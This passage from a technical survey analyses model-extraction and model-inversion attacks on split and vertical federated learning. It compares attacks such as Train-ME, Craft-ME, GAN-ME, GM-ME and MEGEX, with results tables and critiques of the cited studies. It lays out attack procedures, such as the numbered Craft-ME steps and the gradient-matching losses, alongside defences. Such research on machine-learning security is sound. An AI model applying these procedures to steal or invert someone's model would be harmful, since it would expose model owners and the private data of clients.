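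LIME also divides each numerical feature into ranges and returns the edges of the range that the input falls in. Using these edges to place queries raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points in the best case. By default, the edges are quartiles of the data that the service gave to LIME. Attackers who computed quartiles from their own data gained just as much, so the useful part of the explanation was not specific to the model. Magara and colleagues do not extend this finding to neural networks, and they point out that a gradient gives a direction in input space, which the scores do not.

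### Matching predictions and gradients

Milli and colleagues' experiments come close to the ideal comparison. They trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to serve as targets, and then trained copies with the same architectures. The attacker had 10,000 unlabelled images that were not in the target's training set, and queried the target with a random selection of them. In the baseline condition, the target returned only its prediction *f*(*x*), and the copy *f̂* learned by minimising the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs. In the other condition, the target also returned its gradient, and the copy minimised a joint loss:

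ℓ(*x*) = ‖∇*f*(*x*) − ∇*f̂*(*x*)‖² + λ × cross-entropy(*f*(*x*), *f̂*(*x*)).

The first term is zero when the two gradients are equal, and λ controls how much the predictions count. Milli and colleagues call this second kind of request a gradient query, although it also returns a prediction. They tested five architectures, one of them on both datasets, and measured the copies' accuracy on 10,000 test images.

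| Target | Dataset | Reduction in queries when gradients are included |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | about 1,000 times |
| Two layers | MNIST | about 100 times |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | about 100 times |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | at least 100 times |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | about 10 times, to reach 75% accuracy |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. On CIFAR-10, copying the same architecture took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. Gradients therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 100 on both datasets, but the reduction was smaller when the target was a larger network. The VGG-11 result is the most relevant here because Li and colleagues later attacked the same architecture in split federated learning.

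These ratios count queries, but a query that returns a gradient provides much more data than one that returns only a prediction. Oksuz and colleagues note that this makes "one query" an inconsistent unit, and recommend that studies report the size and precision of each response. An MNIST gradient contains at least 784 numbers, one per pixel, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840. A thousand predictions, each with ten class probabilities, contain 10,000. The attacker with gradients needed 100 times fewer queries, but not necessarily much less data. For VGG-11, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold, although a CIFAR-10 gradient contains at least 3,072 numbers, about 300 times as many as a prediction.

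This suggests that much of the benefit of gradients comes from the size of the response. In split learning, the size of the gradient depends on the width of the cut layer. The gradients are no less dangerous in practice, because a service usually limits or charges for queries, not for the numbers it returns.

Jagielski and colleagues found a smaller benefit in preliminary tests of the same technique. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, gradient matching raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%, which removed three in ten of the remaining disagreements. The two findings are compatible, since gradients can save many queries early on and still add little once predictions alone have produced a close copy, as they had here.

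### Unknown architecture and random inputs

Milli and colleagues also tested attackers who did not know the target's architecture. Gradients generally helped more when the copy was more complex than the target. When a two-layer network copied a one-layer network, gradients cut the number of queries about 100-fold, but when a one-layer network copied a two-layer network, the cut was initially only about tenfold. The pattern was less clear for larger networks. Gradients still cut queries about tenfold when VGG-11 copied ResNet-18, but helped very little when ResNet-18 copied VGG-11. Milli and colleagues were unsure which of these two networks was more complex.

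This suggests that how well a split-learning client can use gradients may depend on the surrogate it chooses. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker knows the server's architecture.

In another set of runs, the attacker had no suitable images and sent random numbers from a normal distribution. On MNIST, the convolutional copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients. With predictions alone, it took 10,000 queries to learn anything, and it then reached only 71%. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 10 queries with gradients gave 50% accuracy, while 10,000 queries with predictions alone gave 11%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

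A likely reason is that the target gives similar predictions for most random images, so they carry little information, while the gradients still show how the output would change if the input moved in any direction. This matters for the free-rider in split learning, who may have only noise to send. On CIFAR-10, however, the copies were still poor, and 50% accuracy would be little use to someone who wanted a working classifier.

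### Gradients in data-free extraction

An attacker without images can get better queries than random noise by using the generator from data-free extraction, which is trained to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. To train it, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel. This depends partly on the target's gradient, which the attacker cannot calculate from a single prediction.

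The attack in *Data-Free Model Extraction* estimates the missing information by changing the input slightly in a random direction and seeing how the disagreement changes. An estimate based on a few directions is rough, and a precise one would take thousands of queries for every picture. Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, replaced the estimate with the gradient that an explainable service returns. If *y* is the target's output, *ŷ* is the copy's output and ℓ measures their disagreement, the chain rule gives

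∇ℓ = (∂ℓ/∂*ŷ*)∇*f̂*(*x*) + (∂ℓ/∂*y*)∇*f*(*x*).

The attacker can calculate everything on the right except ∇*f*(*x*), which the explanation supplies. The generator then receives exactly the update it would if the attacker could see inside the target. The explanation must contain a separate gradient for each class, so for CIFAR-10 it has 30,720 numbers, ten times as many as a single gradient.

The target in the main experiment was a ResNet-34 with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The copies reached the following accuracies:

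| Queries | MEGEX | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

In each round of training, MEGEX made one-seventh fewer queries than the prediction-only attack and five-eighths fewer than MAZE, another data-free attack, which uses more queries for each estimate. A reduction of one-seventh is far too small to explain the gap in the table, so most of the improvement must come from training the generator with exact gradients.

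The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The prediction-only figures come from Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara's own runs, but the study that introduced that attack reported 88.1% accuracy with 20 million queries. Against that figure, MEGEX's advantage falls from about 12 percentage points to about 4. A workshop version published in 2024, which Oksuz and colleagues summarise, gives slightly different numbers, with MEGEX needing 2.5 million queries to reach the 81.13% accuracy that the prediction-only attack reached with 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues add that budgets this large do not show that every service offering gradients can be exploited with few queries.

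The advantage also depended on the loss and the dataset. The results in the table came from a loss that adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits. When *MEGEX* used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, both attacks reached 72.1%. There was no gain on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

A 2022 follow-up by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, also called *MEGEX*, added two controls that help explain these results. One attacker had full access to the target's gradients, and another never trained its generator. On CIFAR-10, the MEGEX attack performed about as well as the attacker with full access, as expected from the chain rule. On SVHN, the attacker with the untrained generator did about as well as the other attackers, so that dataset cannot show whether the gradients helped. On Fashion-MNIST, training the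 generator helped, but estimated gradients worked about as well as exact ones. The evidence for a large benefit from exact gradients therefore comes only from CIFAR-10.

### When the predictions are missing

These experiments show that an attacker who receives gradients along with predictions can need far fewer queries. They do not show how well an attacker would do with gradients alone, because every attacker in them also had predictions.

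In Milli and colleagues' most extreme result, one query is enough to recover a one-layer model with two classes, but only because the query returns both the gradient and the prediction. Without the prediction, the gradient of the predicted probability reveals only the direction of the weights, as does the loss gradient discussed earlier. For the deeper networks, Milli and colleagues never trained a copy on the gradient term alone, so their results do not show how much the predictions contributed.

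MEGEX depends on predictions even more directly. The gradient helps train the generator, but the copy learns only from the target's predictions on the generated images, so the attack as designed could not train the copy if the service stopped returning predictions. The formula for the generator's update also uses the prediction *y*.

A review by Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the saving in queries to using explanations "without access to predictions". This does not fit Milli and colleagues' experiments or MEGEX.

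A split-learning client could try to make up for the missing predictions. The first term of Milli and colleagues' loss does not use predictions, so the client could train a surrogate on that term alone, with gradients of the loss in place of gradients of the output. It could also send each activation with every possible label and solve for the class probabilities, as described in the previous section. The differences between the returned gradients would then give it the other information that MEGEX uses.

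With ten classes, the second approach would turn MEGEX's 20 million queries into 200 million gradient queries. A client that held all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have to go through them 4,000 times to send that many during normal training. Even the 1-million-query attack, which produced a copy with 72.1% accuracy, would take 200 passes. These figures are for copying an entire network, and a client that already has the first layers might need far fewer queries.

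## What the client's own layers give away without any gradients

A client that already runs the first layers of a network may be able to replace the server's layers without querying the server. With some labelled examples, it can keep its own layers, train new ones to follow them, and get a classifier almost as good as the original. Li and colleagues tested this attack, which they call Train-ME, alongside four that use gradients, and were surprised that it was among the most effective.

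### Retraining the missing layers

The target in most of their experiments is a VGG-11 that was trained on CIFAR-10 and labels 91.89% of the validation images correctly. It has eight convolutional layers, which scan a picture with small filters, followed by three fully connected layers. The server depth *N* ranges from 2 to 8, so the client holds from nine layers down to three. In the fine-tuning setting, the model is already trained and the server half is frozen or barely changes. In the training-from-scratch setting, ten clients train the model together, with 5,000 images each.

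Li and colleagues' 2023 figures may be slightly too high because they give the best accuracy each copy reached on the validation images. A real attacker has no validation images to use in deciding when to stop. Li, Chen and colleagues pointed this out in *EMGAN* and reported the final accuracy instead.

In Train-ME, the attacker copies the client half, attaches *N* new layers with random weights, and trains the result on its labelled images with cross-entropy loss. At *N* = 8, this took a little over five minutes on one graphics card. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained all eleven layers from random weights on the same images, as an outsider with the same data could.

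| Server depth *N* | Layers the client holds | Train-ME, 1,000 images | Whole network, 1,000 images | Train-ME, 5,000 images | Whole network, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 92.05% | 49.64% | 90.58% | 72.63% |
| 5 | 6 | 90.82% | 49.64% | 89.86% | 72.63% |
| 8 | 3 | 70.28% | 49.64% | 78.64% | 72.63% |

Knowing the client half helps the attacker most when the attacker has little data. With 1,000 images, it adds 41 percentage points at *N* = 5 and 21 at *N* = 8. With 5,000 images, it adds 17 and 6 points, because the attacker can learn more of the network from its own images. The 1,000-image results come from the fine-tuning setting and the 5,000-image results from training from scratch, so small differences between them mean little.

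The abstract of the 2023 paper describes clients who steal a model by querying the server for gradients. Its main result is a copy with over 90% accuracy, less than two points below the target, when the server holds five layers. Train-ME achieves this without gradient queries, reaching 90.82%. SoftTrain-ME, which uses the same images plus information from gradients, also achieves it but scored slightly lower, at 90.48%. The main result is therefore not evidence that gradients leak the model. Gradients matter more to an attacker with no training images, who cannot use Train-ME.

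At *N* = 5, the Train-ME copy agreed with the target on 94.84% of validation images. If the two models made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only about 84%. The attacker never saw the target's predictions, so the shared client half is the most likely reason the copy repeats so many of the target's errors.

Train-ME still benefits from gradients indirectly, because the client half learned its features from the gradients that the server returned during training, and those gradients depended on every client's data. But once training is over, the attacker can work offline, so a limit on queries would not stop the attack and the server would have nothing to detect.

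The attacker does not need to know the server's exact architecture either. At *N* = 5, Li and colleagues tried replacement halves with one more or one fewer layer than the original, and with twice or half as many channels. Accuracy stayed between 90.10% and 90.76%, compared with 90.82% for the original architecture.

### Model completion in vertical federated learning

A similar attack appeared earlier in vertical federated learning, where organisations hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank may know a customer's finances while an online shop knows their purchases. Usually only one organisation has the labels. In the version relevant here, each organisation runs its own first layers, and the one with the labels runs the last layers and returns gradients. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes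 this as split learning applied to data divided by features.

In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an attacker that wants to infer labels it doesn't have. After training ends, the attacker attaches randomly initialised layers to its own half of the model and trains the combined model on a few labelled examples, a method they call "model completion". The attacker also uses its unlabelled data, through a semi-supervised method that trains partly on the model's own guesses. The result is a working classifier, which Fu and colleagues used to infer the labels. In split federated learning, the client already has the labels and wants the classifier itself.

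As a control, they compared the attacker's trained layers with randomly initialised layers of the same design, using the same labels and training method. The attacker was given the left or right half of every CIFAR-10 picture. With ten labels, one per class, the trained layers led to 65.54% accuracy on the training images and 52.35% on new images, compared with 11.57% and 11.38% for the random layers. With 40 labels, accuracy on new images was 62.99% with the trained layers and 16.83% with the random ones. The full model, which saw both halves of each picture, reached 82.80%.

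This comparison isolates the value of the trained client layers more cleanly than Train-ME does, although the split favoured the attacker. The attacker's half was a ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, and the server's half had only four fully connected layers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) that model completion works only because the labels happen to match natural groups in the data. To test this, they changed the task, for instance from recognising handwritten digits to telling odd digits from even ones. The attack's score on MNIST fell from 93.90% to 18.66%, while the full model stayed about as accurate.

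Most of this fall comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues multiplied the attack's accuracy by the chance of guessing correctly on the original task, divided by the chance on the new one. A random guess is right 10% of the time for digits and 50% for odd or even, so a perfect attack would score only 20%. A score of 18.66% means that the attacker classified about 93% of the digits correctly, almost the same as before. When they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, the score fell from 29.62% to 23.52%, but the accuracy before scaling rose to about 47%. These results do not show that a client half becomes useless for labels that cut across the natural groups.

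### What the attacker gains from knowing the client half

The client half was trained on all the clients' images, so it supplies features that the attacker could not have learned from its own data. The attacker only has to learn how to turn those features into labels.

White-box access to the weights of *C* also lets an attacker continue backpropagation from ∂*L*/∂*A* to the input picture and find out how to change the picture to raise or lower the loss. The gradient-based attacks that create their own training images depend on this. An attacker without the weights could still send activations of its choice, but would not know whether a real picture could produce them.

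Finally, the client half, *C*, completes the stolen model. The copy of the server half takes activations as input, so the attacker needs *C* to use it on pictures.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VMask*, tested how well the attack works when the attacker loses some of these layers. They trained models by vertical federated learning, replaced selected layers in the attacker's half with random weights, and then ran model completion with 20 labels per class. For a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, the attack reached 39.02% accuracy when only the first layer was random and 20.26% when every layer was. The layers nearest the input mattered most. For a small network on MNIST, accuracy fell to 54.81% when the first layer was randomised, compared with 83.73% for the fifth. Tan and colleagues suggest that the early layers capture basic features, and that an attacker without them has to adjust all the later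 layers too.

A client normally has the weights of its own layers because it runs those layers itself. *VMask* avoids this with secret sharing, which splits each weight into two random-looking numbers that add up to it and gives one to each party. The two parties then compute the layer together without either seeing its weights. Tan and colleagues hid only selected layers, which reduced model completion to the level of an attacker with a random half. Training a language model of 67 million parameters this way took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. The method assumes that clients follow the protocol. It was designed to protect labels when each party has its own half of the model, so it does not deal with the averaging step of split federated learning.

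Another option is to run the model in secure hardware on the client's device, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running the whole model there can make it up to 50 times slower. Developers therefore often protect only part of a model and leave the rest exposed on an ordinary processor. The researchers tested five such schemes by building a copy from the exposed part and public pre-trained models, then training it on a small number of the target's answers. The copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made when the whole model was hidden. The ratio was 4.24 when the whole model was exposed, so the exposed parts gave an attacker most of the benefit of having the whole model.

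That attacker also received predicted labels, which a split-learning server can withhold. The comparison is still relevant because the attacker received labels in every condition, and the improvement came from the exposed layers. The five schemes also hid different parts of the network. One hid only the final classification layer, which is much less to hide than five or eight layers on a server.

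### Where retraining works less well

Train-ME needs labelled images from the right task. Li, Chen and colleagues tested it in *EMGAN* against a five-layer server half, using a target model with 90.5% accuracy. The copy's accuracy was 71.71% with 50 images, 80.78% with 100 and 83.35% with 200. Even with 50 images, the copy was far more accurate than a whole network that Li and colleagues trained on 1,000 images, which reached 49.64%.

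An attacker may also have images from only a few classes, as a specialist clinic would. Li and colleagues reported that Train-ME at *N* = 5 reached 88.90% accuracy with images from five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 79.30% with two and 46.75% with one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the test as described, because a classifier trained on only two labels gives only those two answers and can be right on at most about 20% of a balanced test set. The attacker in these runs probably had some images from the other classes. Li, Chen and colleagues gave an attacker 50 images from two classes and a stronger method than Train-ME, and its copy reached 19.49% accuracy. A client that sees only some of the classes is therefore probably much less dangerous than the 2023 results suggest.

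Harder datasets also reduce the attack's success. With 1,000 images and *N* = 5, Li and colleagues came very close to the target's accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but fell more than 20 points short on CIFAR-100, where the target had 68.64%. The attacker had only ten images for each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, ten images per class left a gap of about 10 points in the 2024 experiment, so having few examples per class probably explains only part of the difference. Li and colleagues also attacked MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, using 2% and 20% of the training data from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They reported a gap of about 10 points even when the server held only two layers.

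Train-ME's effectiveness also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, it was much less effective against ResNet-20 than against VGG-11, although the server held a similar share of the network. It was also less effective against ResNet-32 than against MobileNetV2. Li and colleagues counted blocks of several layers as single layers in these networks, so *N* = 5 does not mean the same amount of hidden computation as in VGG-11. Server depth is useful for comparing cuts within one network, but it is a poor guide to which of two networks is safer.

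### Using the copy to attack the original

A copy can help an attacker prepare adversarial examples. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with their Train-ME copies made with 1,000 images. FGSM changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the copy's loss. Targeted PGD makes many smaller changes that push the copy towards a chosen wrong label. The table gives the percentage of examples that also fooled the original.

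| Server depth *N* | FGSM | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 77.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 63.1% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 56.9% | 73.4% |
| 8 | 37.7% | 34.2% |

Targeted PGD worked almost perfectly until the server held seven layers. One likely reason is that the copy and the original share the client half, so a change to the picture that disrupts those layers has the same effect in both. An attacker can therefore reliably cause errors in a model without stealing any of the server's weights. But adversarial examples also often transfer between models trained separately on similar data. The results do not include examples made on the network trained entirely from scratch, so they do not show how much of the success depends on the client half.

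### Choosing where to cut the network

These results suggest that the owner should keep more layers on the server. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in vertical federated learning. When they moved the cut three layers towards the input, the accuracy of model completion fell from 83.94% to 64.53% on SVHN and from 52.75% to 26.48% on CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10. The full models remained about as accurate. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) notes that keeping fewer layers on the client also suits phones and other weak devices.

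But a short client half does less to disguise the clients' data. A curious server can try to reconstruct a picture from its activation, an attack called model inversion. In Li and colleagues' version, the server passes 10,000 images of its own through the client half and trains a second network to turn the activations back into pictures. It then applies this network to the activations that clients send. Li and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed pixels, where a lower error means less privacy. The error fell as the server half grew, from 0.0217 at *N* = 4 to 0.0114 at *N* = 5.

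In *EMGAN*, Li, Chen and colleagues set a minimum reconstruction error of 0.025 for choosing where to cut the model. They found that the shortest client half that meets this minimum for VGG-11 has six layers on CIFAR-10, leaving five on the server, and five layers on CIFAR-100. This makes *N* = 5 the realistic case for CIFAR-10.

The 2023 results do not support the same choice. With the same network, dataset and cut, the error was 0.0114, less than half the required minimum. Even with seven client layers, the error was only 0.0217, still below the minimum. If the owner used these measurements, the client would need at least eight layers, and Train-ME could reproduce the remaining three almost perfectly. The difference may come from how each study trained its inversion network. Either way, the "secure" cut depends on the attack the owner tests against.

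Pixel error is also an imperfect measure of privacy. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, preferred measures of structure and visual similarity because they agree better with human judgement. Their attack steers a diffusion model, a type of image generator, until the client half produces the same activation for the generated picture as for the private one. The generator has learned what pictures look like, which helps it fill in details that the activation has lost. In tests on ten images from each of three datasets, the attack recovered recognisable images from deep layers of CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used vision models. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) raises the same concern about the internal states of language models. If such attacks work on the model being trained, the owner may have to give clients even more layers to protect their data, or accept that no cut protects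 it fully.

The server in these tests can run the client half itself, which in split federated learning requires a copy of the clients' weights. *LightSplit* (2026) describes ways to do without that copy, such as training a substitute for the client half on public data. In *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), networks trained on activations from the first round of ordinary split federated learning produced medical images that resembled the originals, so a server may not have to wait for training to finish.

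Defences against inversion could make it easier to choose how many layers the client holds. Li, Chen and colleagues point to earlier work that trains the client half to resist reconstruction, so that fewer client layers give the same protection. The server could then hold more of the network, which would make both Train-ME and their own attack less effective. Penalising large weights in the client half also weakens Train-ME, but it makes the original model somewhat less accurate.

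## Experiments on a server model that stays fixed

Train-ME, the retraining attack, needs labelled pictures from the right task. A client without any, such as a free-rider, can learn about the server half only from gradients. Li and colleagues built three attacks for such clients, called Craft-ME, GAN-ME and GM-ME. A fourth, SoftTrain-ME, adds gradients to Train-ME. They first tested all four on a server half that stays the same throughout the attack, which is easier for the attacker.

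### Why fine-tuning gives consistent gradients

The gradient a client receives depends on the activation and label it sent and on the server's weights at that moment. If the server freezes its weights, the same activation and label always produce the same gradient, apart from random effects such as dropout. The attacker can then collect gradients over many training rounds and treat them all as information about one function.

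Fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a new task, comes close to this because the server either freezes its half or updates it with a very small learning rate. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers now often propose split learning for fine-tuning large language models, because few organisations can run a whole one. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that freezes the server's layers and trains only the clients' layers.

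Other designs let the server's half change a little through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, usually with less than 1% as many parameters. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SplitCom*, argue that the gradients for a given training example then stay highly correlated from one epoch (a full pass through the data) to the next. To save bandwidth, the server sends nothing if the new gradient points in nearly the same direction as the last one for that example, and the client reuses the old one.

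Gradients treated as nearly the same can still differ considerably. In one version of *SplitCom*, the server skipped sending a gradient to the client's first layers if its cosine similarity to the old one was above a threshold. The threshold was 0.77 to 0.79 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.925 to 0.945 for a larger one, which allows the gradient to turn by almost 40 degrees and about 20 degrees, respectively. Training can tolerate that much error, but an attack that relies on exact values might fail.

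A follow-up by the same group, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SplitLite*, separates the two causes of the change. If *G* is the returned gradient, *A* the activation and θ the server's trainable weights, then for small changes

Δ*G* ≈ (∂*G*/∂*A*)Δ*A* + (∂*G*/∂θ)Δθ.

The first term arises because the client's layers have changed, so the same input now produces a different activation. An attacker can remove this term by saving an activation and resending it unchanged. Only the server's updates then affect the returned gradient, and if the server half is frozen, the second term is zero as well.

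Li and colleagues attacked a fixed target, the pre-trained VGG-11 described earlier, which has 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and allowed 100,000 gradient queries. An honest client with 5,000 images makes that many queries in 20 epochs, so the number would not look unusual in a long training run. A fine-tuning run may be shorter. *SplitCom* trained its larger GPT-2 model for ten epochs, in which the same client would make only 50,000 queries.

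### Craft-ME

Craft-ME creates its own training pictures. It works as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a label and starts with a picture made of random noise.
2. It runs the picture through the client half, sends the activation to the server with the chosen label, and receives the gradient.
3. It continues the backpropagation through the client half to the picture, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
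4. After a number of such steps, it saves the picture with its label and starts on another.
5. Once it has enough pictures for every class, it attaches a surrogate with random weights to the client half and trains it on the saved pairs with cross-entropy loss.

The server never reveals the loss, but the attacker can track progress using the gradient, which shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the chosen label approaches 1. Craft-ME starts with a label and finds a picture that the server would classify that way. The attacker can therefore get labelled examples even if the server blocks prediction queries, although each one takes several gradient queries. If each picture took 20 queries, 100,000 queries would produce 5,000 pictures.

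The idea comes from research on knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Earlier work found that examples with a small loss were particularly useful for this. But the server classifies such examples with great confidence, so they probably lie far from the boundary between two classes and give the attacker's surrogate little information about where that boundary is.

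### GAN-ME

GAN-ME replaces the individual pictures with a generator, a network that takes a label and a list of random numbers and produces a picture. The attacker runs the picture through the client half and sends the activation and label to the server. It then backpropagates the gradient the server returns through the client half and into the generator, and adjusts the generator's weights to lower the server's loss. Once trained, the generator can produce any number of labelled pictures without further queries, and the attacker uses them to train the surrogate.

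GAN-ME is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones, but GAN-ME's generator has no such opponent. In data-free extraction, the generator learns from the target's predictions. This attacker doesn't have those predictions, so Li and colleagues trained their generator to produce inputs that the target classifies confidently.

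A generator with this goal can easily succeed by finding one good picture for each class and producing it every time. Li and colleagues ran into this problem, known as mode collapse, and added a term to the generator's loss from *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). The term penalises the generator if different random numbers lead to the same picture. The pictures did not look like photographs even at the end of training, but they were varied and had a small loss.

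### GM-ME

Craft-ME and GAN-ME use gradients to find pictures, and the surrogate itself learns only from pictures and labels. In GM-ME, the surrogate learns from the gradients directly. The attacker takes pictures from a related dataset and trains the surrogate *Ŝ* to minimise

ℓ(*x*, *y*) = ‖∇ₓ*L*(*Ŝ*(*C*(*x*)), *y*) − ∇ₓ*L*(*S*(*C*(*x*)), *y*)‖².

Here *C* is the client half, *S* is the real server half, and ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the picture. The surrogate's training loss is zero when the surrogate returns the same gradient as the server. This training loss is the gradient term from Milli and colleagues' experiments, except that it uses the gradient of *L* instead of the gradient of the output, and it omits their term for predictions.

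The attacker does not need the right labels for its pictures, and it queries each picture with several labels to obtain as much information as possible. If the surrogate matched the server's gradients for all ten labels, it would usually have to assign the same probabilities to that picture as the server does, because the ten gradients together determine those probabilities under the rank condition given earlier. The gradients that GM-ME collects can therefore contain all the information in the predictions that the server withholds, and more. If the attack fails, it is probably because it is hard to train a network to match gradients, not because the gradients contain too little information.

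This training is unusually hard. To improve the match, the attacker has to know how the surrogate's gradient would change if its weights changed, which requires second derivatives. ReLU networks make this harder because a hidden unit's bias affects the matrix *J* of logit derivatives only by switching units on or off. These changes are abrupt, so the derivatives that gradient descent uses don't show when a small adjustment would switch a unit on or off.

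### SoftTrain-ME

SoftTrain-ME starts with the same labelled training images as Train-ME. The attacker queries each image with its true label and with every wrong one, then uses the gradients to make a soft label, which spreads a small part of the weight over the wrong classes. With 1,000 images and ten classes, this takes 10,000 queries. The attacker then trains the surrogate on both the soft and true labels.

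The method comes from Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, who wanted to improve ordinary training. They produced one saliency map for each class and compared the maps. If the same parts of a picture support both "cat" and "dog", the two maps are similar, and the classes probably are too. For an image with true class *c*, they gave the true class a fixed weight α, such as 0.9, and gave each wrong class *k* the weight

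*q*ₖ = (1 − α) × (cos(*e*ₖ, *e*꜀) + 1) / Σₘ (cos(*e*ₘ, *e*꜀) + 1),

where *e*ₖ is the map for class *k*, cos is the cosine similarity, and the sum covers all the wrong classes. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, and adding 1 keeps every weight from becoming negative.

Li and colleagues use the gradient for label *k* as *e*ₖ. Their printed formula leaves out the +1 in the numerator but keeps it in the denominator, so the weights no longer add up to 1 and some are negative. This may be a misprint.

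Applying the formula to gradients of the loss creates a more serious problem. As the section on mathematics showed, these gradients sum to zero when each is multiplied by the probability of its class, so the true label's gradient points in the opposite direction to the weighted sum of the others. If one wrong class has most of the remaining probability, the true label's gradient points almost exactly opposite to that class's gradient. The formula then gives the least weight to the wrong class to which the server assigns the highest probability.

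The worked example from that section shows the effect. Its three gradients were (−0.3, 0.4), (0.7, −0.6) and (−0.3, −0.6). If class 1 is the true one and α is 0.9, the calculation gives:

| Wrong class | Server's probability | Cosine with the gradient for class 1 | Weight with +1 in the numerator | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.98 | 0.004 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.45 | 0.096 | −0.08 |

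The server assigns class 2 three times the probability of class 3, but Gu and colleagues' formula gives it less than a twentieth of the weight. Their own method does not have this problem because it compares explanations of the outputs, not gradients of the loss. The attacker could also avoid it by using the same ten gradients to solve for the server's probabilities, which would make better soft labels.

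### Results at three depths

The table gives each copy's accuracy, then its fidelity, and includes Train-ME for comparison. The two attacks with training data had 1,000 images.

| Attack | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.64% / 98.23% | 83.46% / 86.32% | 35.48% / 36.11% |
| GAN-ME | 91.86% / 98.42% | 84.93% / 87.49% | 18.82% / 18.62% |
| GM-ME | 92.02% / 99.87% | 80.28% / 84.33% | 12.45% / 12.63% |
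| SoftTrain-ME | 91.99% / 99.10% | 90.48% / 94.67% | 71.32% / 72.45% |
| Train-ME (no gradients) | 92.05% / 99.29% | 90.82% / 94.84% | 70.28% / 71.79% |

When the server holds only two layers, every attack produces a copy about as accurate as the original. The accuracies are too close to rank the attacks, but the fidelities are more informative. GM-ME's copy disagreed with the target on 13 of every 10,000 images, compared with 71 for Train-ME. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that an attacker can learn something about the server half from gradients that it cannot learn from the client half and 1,000 training images. The result also agrees with the mathematics, since the last two layers of VGG-11 are fully connected and an attacker can in principle recover such a network exactly from its gradients.

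At *N* = 5, the three attacks without training data fall 7 to 12 percentage points short of the target. At *N* = 8, they fail. GM-ME's copy is barely better than guessing, and even Craft-ME's does worse than an entire network trained from scratch on 1,000 images.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because besides recording the best accuracy during training, Li and colleagues tried different settings for each attack and reported the ones that worked best. An attacker with 1,000 labelled images could set some aside to choose the settings, but one with none would need another method, such as checking how well the surrogate reproduces gradients it was not trained on.

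### Why the attacks get worse with depth

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater number of unknown parameters and the more complicated inputs to the server half. When the client holds nine layers, the activation it sends already separates the classes well, so the surrogate has little left to learn. When the client holds only three, the activation contains mostly simple features such as edges and textures, and the surrogate has to learn how these combine into objects.

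The comparison with Train-ME shows that the number of parameters is only part of the explanation. Both methods train the same kind of surrogate from random weights with the same loss, but Craft-ME uses crafted pictures and Train-ME uses real ones. The gap between them is less than half a point at *N* = 2, about 7 points at *N* = 5 and 35 points at *N* = 8. Crafted pictures are therefore a good substitute for real ones only when the server holds few layers. A likely reason is that a deep server half will confidently classify many patterns that look nothing like photographs, and a surrogate can learn to recognise those patterns without learning to recognise real objects.

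GAN-ME is slightly better than Craft-ME at *N* = 2 and *N* = 5 but much worse at *N* = 8. GAN-ME trains a whole generator using the server's gradients, while Craft-ME only adjusts one image at a time.

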